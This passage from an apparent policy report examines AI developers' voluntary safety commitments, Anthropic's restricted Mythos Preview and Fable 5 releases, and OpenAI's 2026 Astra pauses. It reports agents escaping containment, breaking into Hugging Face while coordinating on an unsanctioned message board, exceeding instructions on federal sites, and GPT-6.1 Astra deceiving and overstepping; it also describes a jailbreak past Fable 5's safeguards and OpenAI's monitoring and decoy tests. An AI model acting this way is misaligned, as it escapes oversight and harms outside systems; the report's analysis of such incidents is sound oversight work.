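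The remaining promise to delay applies only to "highly capable" models, which in February 2026 meant models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Whether Anthropic must delay such a model depends on where it and its competitors stand. The first three rows below summarise its commitments, and the last row shows the case they don't cover.

| What Anthropic believes about its rivals | What Anthropic promises |
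|---|---|
| No rival will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
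| A rival is close and its safeguards are weak | Nothing about delay |

The policy no longer requires Anthropic to wait when it is in a close race with a careless competitor, which is when commercial pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic does promise to delay if it has a clear lead, but that delay can end because a rival catches up, even if the hazard is unchanged. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

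Anthropic replaced the old promise with two kinds of publication. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of dated goals that Anthropic calls public but not binding. The other is a risk report every three to six months, in which the company must describe the dangers of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. Outside experts must review the report if it covers highly capable models and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's safeguards are adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

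The Roadmap has produced some published results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic chose a goal it had "moderate confidence" of reaching and graded its own work. Such a goal can speed up safety work, but missing it would not have stopped any model.

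Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing even where its commitments do not apply. These statements describe Anthropic's intentions but add no obligation, since any company is free to pause. Later in April, the company strengthened outside oversight by letting the trust demand an external review and veto the choice of reviewers.

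The July revision is harder to assess. It changed the definition of a highly capable model, on which the remaining promises to delay and the duty to seek external review depend. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles, probably with much help from automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. If AI tools made researchers far more productive just as the easy discoveries ran out, and overall progress stayed at its old speed, Anthropic would not count the second threshold as crossed, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it says has been difficult to define. It says the July text was still in force on 2 December.

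### Why Anthropic changed it, and what critics said

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic judged its models by the danger they posed on their own, but under the new one it also considers how much they add to the danger from other developers' models.

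That second way of assessing risk can justify each company's release even when the companies should not all go ahead. If five developers have equally dangerous models, each can say that its own release adds little to the risk from the other four, and all five will release. Anthropic's rules for risk reports partly guard against this by requiring the company to admit when the total risk is high and to describe what it has done to persuade governments to act, but they still allow it to go ahead.

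Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It wrote that it had expected capability thresholds to produce agreement about danger, but had found a "zone of ambiguity" instead. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with people took so long that stronger models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic had applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

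Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the next level's demands alone. The strictest security standard defined by RAND, a research institute, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and RAND considered it currently unattainable without help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. It changed the promise in anticipation of a situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones carry on, and it acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

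In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI thought it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice. GovAI valued the new reports, though they still relied mostly on the company's own account. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, was less forgiving. In October 2026 he included the abandoned promise in a list of nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list alongside Amodei's answer. Calvin also cited deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. He implies that giving up a promise to stop matters more when a company is accelerating that quickly.

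Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he answered with nine of his own decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. Those decisions are a reason to think the company will sometimes hold back voluntarily, but they don't show what it would do in a close race, a case the policy leaves open. In November Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he favoured slowing down. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That is a much higher bar than a missing safeguard, and Anthropic's leaders would decide when it was met.

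OpenAI had adopted its own competitor clause in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. In that version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

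OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met these conditions, as Anthropic does with its own, but the two policies differ when the facts are unclear. OpenAI must keep its safeguards until it has found grounds for lowering them, whereas under version 3 Anthropic must delay a highly capable model only once it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. Such evidence will often be missing, so Anthropic's commitment will often not apply.

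### How well companies keep voluntary promises

Broader evidence comes from the eight commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House, starting in July 2023. These included testing models before release, protecting their weights and reporting publicly on what the models could do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

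OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was 53%. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. These scores measure what outsiders could confirm, so a company with excellent security that says nothing about it would also score zero. Companies have some reason to keep quiet about how they guard their most valuable property, but lawmakers can't be sure a company has kept a promise they can't verify.

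Unlike the White House promises, the commitments made in Seoul in 2024 could require a company to stop. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks, define intolerable levels of risk and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below those levels. Anthropic signed, and its refusal in version 3 to commit to following its own recommendations unilaterally is hard to reconcile with that agreement. However, each signatory sets its own thresholds and can therefore say that it has not crossed them.

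Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the frameworks that twelve of the twenty signatories had published by the end of 2025 against established risk management practice in other industries. None scored above 35%. One of the most common failings was not specifying the capabilities at which the company would pause development. Most signatories thus kept the easily checked promise to publish a framework, but did much worse at setting the conditions that might have forced them to stop.

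### Can lawmakers use a promise that the company can rewrite?

Amending a published rule is easier for a company than breaking it, and it allowed Anthropic to give up its promise to pause without ever breaking it. Anthropic's revisions in March and May 2025 came shortly before ASL-3 took effect, and version 3 came as its models approached the threshold for automating research. Each change had a plausible justification, but the timing supports critics who expect such promises to weaken when they begin to constrain the company.

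The promise had some effect before it was rewritten. Anthropic says it led the company to build filters against chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place without help from rivals or governments. It gave up the commitment where it expected the next safeguards to be very expensive or impossible, which are the cases where the public would most need it to keep the promise.

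Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online, with marked-up copies of most revisions, so anyone can see that the promise was removed and when. Nobody could have checked the earlier decision to hold back Claude this way, because it was unpublished. In February 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, also said publicly that it expected to build models for which it could not guarantee adequate safeguards on its own, an admission that did not help its reputation. A legislator could reasonably have been more worried by that admission than reassured by the original promise. But readers can compare only the wording, so they cannot tell whether Anthropic was right that Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold.

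Legislators could also copy the 2023 text, which set out a test, a deadline for repeating it, and what had to happen before training could resume. A law could apply these rules to every frontier developer and bar those developers from amending them, which would answer Anthropic's complaint that a careful company loses out by stopping alone. Anthropic wrote in version 3 that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough.

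Copying the old text into law would be a mistake, however, because a law would not solve the other problems that Anthropic ran into. The tests would still give ambiguous results, and a rule that forbade training until a company met RAND's strictest security standard might amount to an indefinite ban. Anthropic's experience with the original policy suggests that the evidence will usually be unclear, so legislators would need to say who makes the decision in such cases and what a developer must do until then.

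A law that only holds companies to their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such frameworks, and Anthropic meets these requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin objected that this document is weaker than the RSP and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the document, too, as necessary for flexibility. Legislators who want the rule that Anthropic announced in 2023 will have to write it into the law themselves.

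## Claude Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and the government's response

In April 2026, six weeks after replacing its promise to pause, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release anyway. Within ten weeks, President Trump signed an executive order on early access to such models, and a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two newer models.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

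Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came from its skill at writing code and carrying out long tasks unaided. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks. In a few weeks, Anthropic's staff used it to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance.

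Anthropic described three of the model's findings. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. In FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, so that someone with an ordinary account could take full control of the machine.

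According to a summary of the model's system card, also titled *Project Glasswing*, the model had saturated capture-the-flag benchmarks, in which a hacker recovers hidden text from a deliberately vulnerable system. Once a model scores near the maximum, such a test can establish only its minimum skill.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for cybersecurity, mainly to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it learned. After the free period, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

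Anthropic also said it wanted to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and that it planned to try those safeguards first on a less dangerous model. It had set no such condition when it kept the first Claude private in 2022.

By mid-June Anthropic had extended access to about 150 more organisations. It reported that finding flaws no longer held defenders back, and that the slow part was now verifying them, telling the right people and writing repairs. A restricted release protects the public only as fast as people can do that work, so the number of flaws found is a poor guide to how long a developer should wait before releasing a model more widely.

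### What outsiders could check

The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had fixed the three flaws before Anthropic described them, so people outside the company had agreed there was something to fix. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. Anyone who later sees the document can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had written it by April, but this doesn't prove that the flaw was serious. The total of "thousands" was still Anthropic's own count.

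The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and spies on foreign communications for the US government, was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks. If so, an agency with great expertise and no reason to promote Anthropic had found the model useful for attack as well as defence.

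The danger was probably not limited to Anthropic's models, however. Willison, an independent software developer, thought the large number of vulnerabilities about to emerge might justify a huge investment of time and money. But he also noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding security flaws and that OpenAI had stronger models coming soon. Defenders therefore probably had only a short head start.

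Restricting access to a model can also be good publicity. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, noted in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it was not offering commercially. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui argue more broadly that Anthropic's warnings helped persuade investors, ahead of a possible share sale, that the company led the industry in managing risk. They also in effect accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture for recommending mandatory testing, since it already pays for such tests.

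The terms of the release are consistent with that suspicion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were partners in the project and also sold access to the model through their cloud services. The free credits presumably cost Anthropic much less than their face value. But Anthropic did give up public sales of its best model for nine weeks, and it made claims that others could easily have disproved if they were false. OpenBSD's developers, for example, would have known if there had been no flaw to repair. A legislator could believe that publicity was part of the motive and still take the danger seriously.

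### From the announcement to the executive order

Anthropic was already discussing the model with US officials when it announced the restriction. The Trump administration had revoked Biden's main order on AI safety soon after taking office. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that Trump thereby discarded tools designed to reveal the risks his officials were now reacting to.

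Months of reported debate followed inside the administration, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Officials worried that advanced models would speed up cyberattacks but were reluctant to regulate. Trump was due to sign a broad order on 21 May, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology industry figures, according to Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. He signed a narrower version on 2 June.

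The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how good AI models are at cyberattacks and a voluntary scheme for early government access to models. The director of the NSA would use the testing process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary scheme, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", chosen jointly by the government and the developer. The order says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

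The scheme resembles what Anthropic had just done. Developers are expected to give a dangerous model to selected defenders before releasing it more widely, but the government now gets access before those defenders. In that respect, Anthropic's restraint, or something very like it, became a template for a voluntary policy.

It is less clear how far Anthropic's decision to withhold the model served as evidence. The order names neither Anthropic nor Mythos Preview, and refers only to "new national security considerations". The law firm Lewis Brisbois identified the emergence of new frontier models as the catalyst. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview proved "beyond doubt" that AI models now had strategic consequences for nations. He thanked the administration for its order and asked for a binding law that would let the government block unsafe models. But nobody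 can say whether officials were responding to the model's abilities or to Anthropic's restraint. They might have reacted even faster if the company had started selling the model.

The order did not cite any government test results either. The government still had to build its testing process. Once it did, the NSA's measurements, rather than a company's caution, would determine which models the scheme covered. Anthropic's decision probably helped bring the subject to the president's attention, but it had no formal role in what came next.

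The public would not see the measurements either. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's group for evaluating AI, did not get the central role. Days after the signing, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety.

### Fable 5 and the Commerce Department's order

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It said the model's capabilities were similar to those of Mythos Preview. The difference was in the safeguards, which were supposed to stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic gave a version without the strict safeguards, Mythos 5, to a small number of trusted organisations.

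Fable 5 also refused some requests to help build frontier models. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid accelerating AI development, while critics suspected it didn't want its model to help competitors. The company had intended to hide from users when this limit applied, but dropped the plan after a backlash.

Fable 5 was available to the public for three days. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were subject to export controls, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off access to both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

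The executive order of 2 June disclaimed mandatory licensing, but only for the scheme it created. Ten days later the Commerce Department issued a directive imposing a licensing requirement under its export control powers. Export controls exist mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, but US law can treat showing such technology to a foreigner in California as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of these powers in this way. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the government did not publish the directive, which by Anthropic's account cited "national security authorities".

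The department reportedly acted on a warning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to give forbidden cybersecurity help. Anthropic admitted that jailbreaks were possible and said probably no developer could yet rule them out. It called this one narrow and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same capability. It also said Fable 5's safeguards were much more effective than those of any earlier model, and that the government had not sent it a detailed written justification.

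Anthropic did not dispute that governments should have such a power, but it wanted them to use it through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The company kept developing the models, and on 6 October it announced that approved security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including a later version, Claude Mythos 5.1.

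### When a developer and a government disagree about safety

By June the government was more cautious than Anthropic, which in April had itself been more cautious than the law required. The company's earlier decision strengthened the government's case. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too dangerous to release publicly because it lacked safeguards, so the safety of Fable 5 depended on safeguards that Amazon's researchers had reportedly got around. The Center for AI Safety argued that if people could easily get around them, Fable 5 could pose national security risks large enough to justify intervention if any other technology posed them.

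The seriousness of the jailbreak depends on how easily it worked and how much it unlocked. Recovering one narrow skill is a much smaller problem than restoring the full capabilities of Mythos 5 in Fable 5. Independent testers could have determined which had happened by trying the method on a range of tasks and repeating the test on GPT-5.5. But the government kept its reasons secret, so outsiders had to rely mostly on the description from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the problem.

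The two sides may also have judged Fable 5 by different standards. Anthropic compared it with what people could already get from competitors, as its rewritten scaling policy encourages. An official responsible for national security could reasonably ask how much harm the model might do by itself. If the model was dangerous and competitors already sold the same capability, GPT-5.5 needed the same scrutiny, and restricting only Anthropic would have left that capability on sale elsewhere.

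The directive was poorly suited to the problem. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, and the directive covered foreign employees whom Anthropic might have needed to repair the safeguards. Government agencies also treated Anthropic inconsistently. Axios noted that the Pentagon had blacklisted the company as too dangerous for government use while the NSA was reportedly using its model. Governments can have mixed motives for stopping a release, as companies can for delaying one.

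The order also gave developers a reason to say less about danger, since Anthropic had publicly warned about its new class of models and the government restricted them two months later. However, a warning from Amazon, whose cloud division was a partner in Project Glasswing, reportedly triggered the order. Independent testers with access to a model can discover problems that its developer has missed or judged acceptable, and lawmakers have much more reason to rely on these testers than on a company's willingness to hold back. Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5 showed only that the company thought the safeguards were good enough.

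### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Mythos Preview also helped attack cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

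In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government promptly. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that Google had reported similar progress to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption, he wrote, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

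The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Faisal (2026) relays this from the New York Times in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reported a request from the administration but could not establish whether every company had complied. He wrote that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on such reports and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

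This time, officials cited the companies in public. On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*). The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies' findings prompted the warning, and the government learned of those findings without any company having to pause.

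In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used internally, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not announce a pause, and the research itself could continue under these limits.

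In the statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Federal agencies have until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest. Replacing a company's encryption quickly is expensive and earns little public credit, so this promise is more informative than the statement's reassurances. It suggests that the companies believed their own findings.

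*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) opposed slowing the research but accepted that researchers should be careful about how and when they disclose a dangerous discovery, because people need time to repair their systems. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argued that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. She also argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, and that a pause at those laboratories would not stop an adversary from finding the same weakness. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the two AI companies, which had an interest in continuing, cited her in their statement.

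Her argument is strong here because the weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, so defenders who learn of the problem early can switch to those. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which also supports her view that others will find them, though both companies had unreleased models that an adversary may not be able to match for some time. Her argument is weaker against the fear of theft, because nobody can steal a weakness that has not been discovered, and each month before its discovery gives banks and hospitals more time to change their systems.

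The reported request was also milder than a full pause, since a small team could have continued the work. Goldwasser welcomed closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. But the scrutiny she values comes from many independent researchers checking one another's work in the open, and a small team coordinating with an intelligence agency would exclude nearly all of them.

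## OpenAI's pauses on its Astra models, August to October 2026

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of what outsiders might do with it. That summer OpenAI also had to worry about what its own models were doing inside the company. Between July and October 2026 it stopped parts of its work several times, mostly work on Astra or its successors. It released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI stopped different things for different reasons, though the press called nearly all of these decisions pauses.

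| What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The break-in at Hugging Face in July | After two weeks |
| Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Test results announced on 7 August | Bit by bit, as each piece of work met the rules |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The break-in and the test results together | 28 August |
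| Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An escape from a training environment on 20 September | 1 October |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and overstepping in internal tests, made public on 28 September | Never: GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November instead |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, could hack. The agents left the exercise and broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR (2026), which investigated the agents' behaviour, described a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned shared message board. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, counted at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three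 weeks, with safeguards deliberately lowered. Developers often lower safeguards for such tests because a model that refuses to hack will score badly even if it is skilled, but doing so makes it far more important to contain the model within the test environment.

OpenAI first stopped frontier models on its research computers from doing any work that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided job by job what could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended monitoring.

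OpenAI described the two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August after the pause had ended. Anyone who relied on this announcement therefore learned of the pause too late to ask questions during it. OpenAI also admitted in the post that, before the break-in, it had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

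### What "Critical" means and what it requires

Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI slowed work on the model because of a rule in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. OpenAI uses the framework to grade how dangerous a model could be in several fields, including biology and cybersecurity. It had rated its previous models no higher than "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical".

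A model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws, including the most severe ones, in many important, well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about are called zero-day exploits. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

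A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Requiring them during development makes sense because somebody might steal a model this good at hacking, or it might attack outside systems from within the laboratory, as weaker models had just done. But OpenAI designs the tests, assigns the rating and decides whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

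On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from a few days of tests and expert opinion that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It did not wait for proof, which is the right approach when test results are ambiguous. Anthropic had done the same after its own biology tests gave unclear results.

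OpenAI paused only internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments, encrypted weights and tighter limits on tools and network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. Altman wrote that the company needed a little longer to release Astra safely, "but hopefully not too long", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

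Eleven days later OpenAI said a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting, and that it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs gave it more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Altman was blunter with the journalist Alex Heath, saying in remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they did things their developers did not intend. A legislator could learn more from that remark than from most of the official post, which discussed misaligned behaviour largely as a danger that would grow.

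### The conditions for restarting

OpenAI's August post describes the new monitoring in unusual detail. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

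That last rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which few of the voluntary promises discussed so far do. It also takes more computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. This extra computing continues after the pause ends, so it is a better sign than the lost weeks of how seriously OpenAI took the problem.

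OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model it had rated Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because a model may have seen the answers to a public test in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke through the defences of a web browser and took full control of an operating system. The precaution of 7 August had been justified, at least by OpenAI's own measurements.

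OpenAI also published evidence that its safeguards had improved. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 59%. The failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is still high for a model that can break into well-defended systems. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the risk from repeated attempts is why OpenAI needed defences beyond the model's refusals, which included separate filters and closer limits on high-risk accounts.

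OpenAI recreated the conditions of the July test to check whether the model itself might attack someone. It set very hard problems and planted decoys to tempt the model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

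OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after saying that the model might be Critical. Anthropic had taken nine weeks to get from Mythos Preview to Fable 5. Like Anthropic, OpenAI at first gave only a small group access to the most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the most capable that OpenAI had ever broadly deployed.

### The escape of 20 September

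On 20 September, soon after OpenAI introduced the new controls, an agent working on an information-gathering task reached an outside chatbot service from a training environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet. The Beijing business daily 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI blocked the route at two layers and considered the incident less severe than earlier ones.

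Detection had improved since July, when the agents had carried on for days. But containment had failed again, and the software could send thousands of messages in 18 minutes. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had also failed. More troubling still, the model's training already penalised such escapes. OpenAI decided to abandon that training run and start a new one with more measures to keep the model on its task.

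On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training, testing and tool use of its latest models. ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use its models continued as normal. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the announcement came hours after a separate disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites over the summer. In one case they gathered freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

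OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. It resumed on 1 October, six days after the announcement. Because the condition was OpenAI's own confidence, nobody else could verify that it had been met. Biologists in 1974 had at least tied the end of their moratorium to an international meeting and a set of guidelines.

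Despite the pause, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" while it led China. He had, however, agreed that week with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, during that month's pause, OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

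Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. That ability makes both faults more serious, because someone who checks every step will catch the model overstepping, but someone who leaves it alone for a day has to rely on its own report of what it did.

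OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most aligned model, 25 days before the news that its successor was too deceptive to sell. OpenAI's good results in early September evidently did not carry over to the next version. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford gave a possible reason in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He said that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily deal with the cause, so developers need evidence that the improvement holds in other situations.

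Barez called OpenAI's willingness to stop "great news". Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car knowing that its brakes sometimes fail. His comparison is fair about the duty itself but leaves out how it is enforced. Regulators set standards for brakes, and a court can examine a manufacturer that ignored a defect, whereas OpenAI itself set the standard for GPT-6.1 Astra, measured the model against it and announced the result. Baronchelli added that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

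The decision also concerned release and did not settle how OpenAI's own staff could use the model. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe whether a model was inside the company or available to users. The wider pause restricted internal use as well from 25 September to 1 October, but after that, withholding the release protected only people outside the company.

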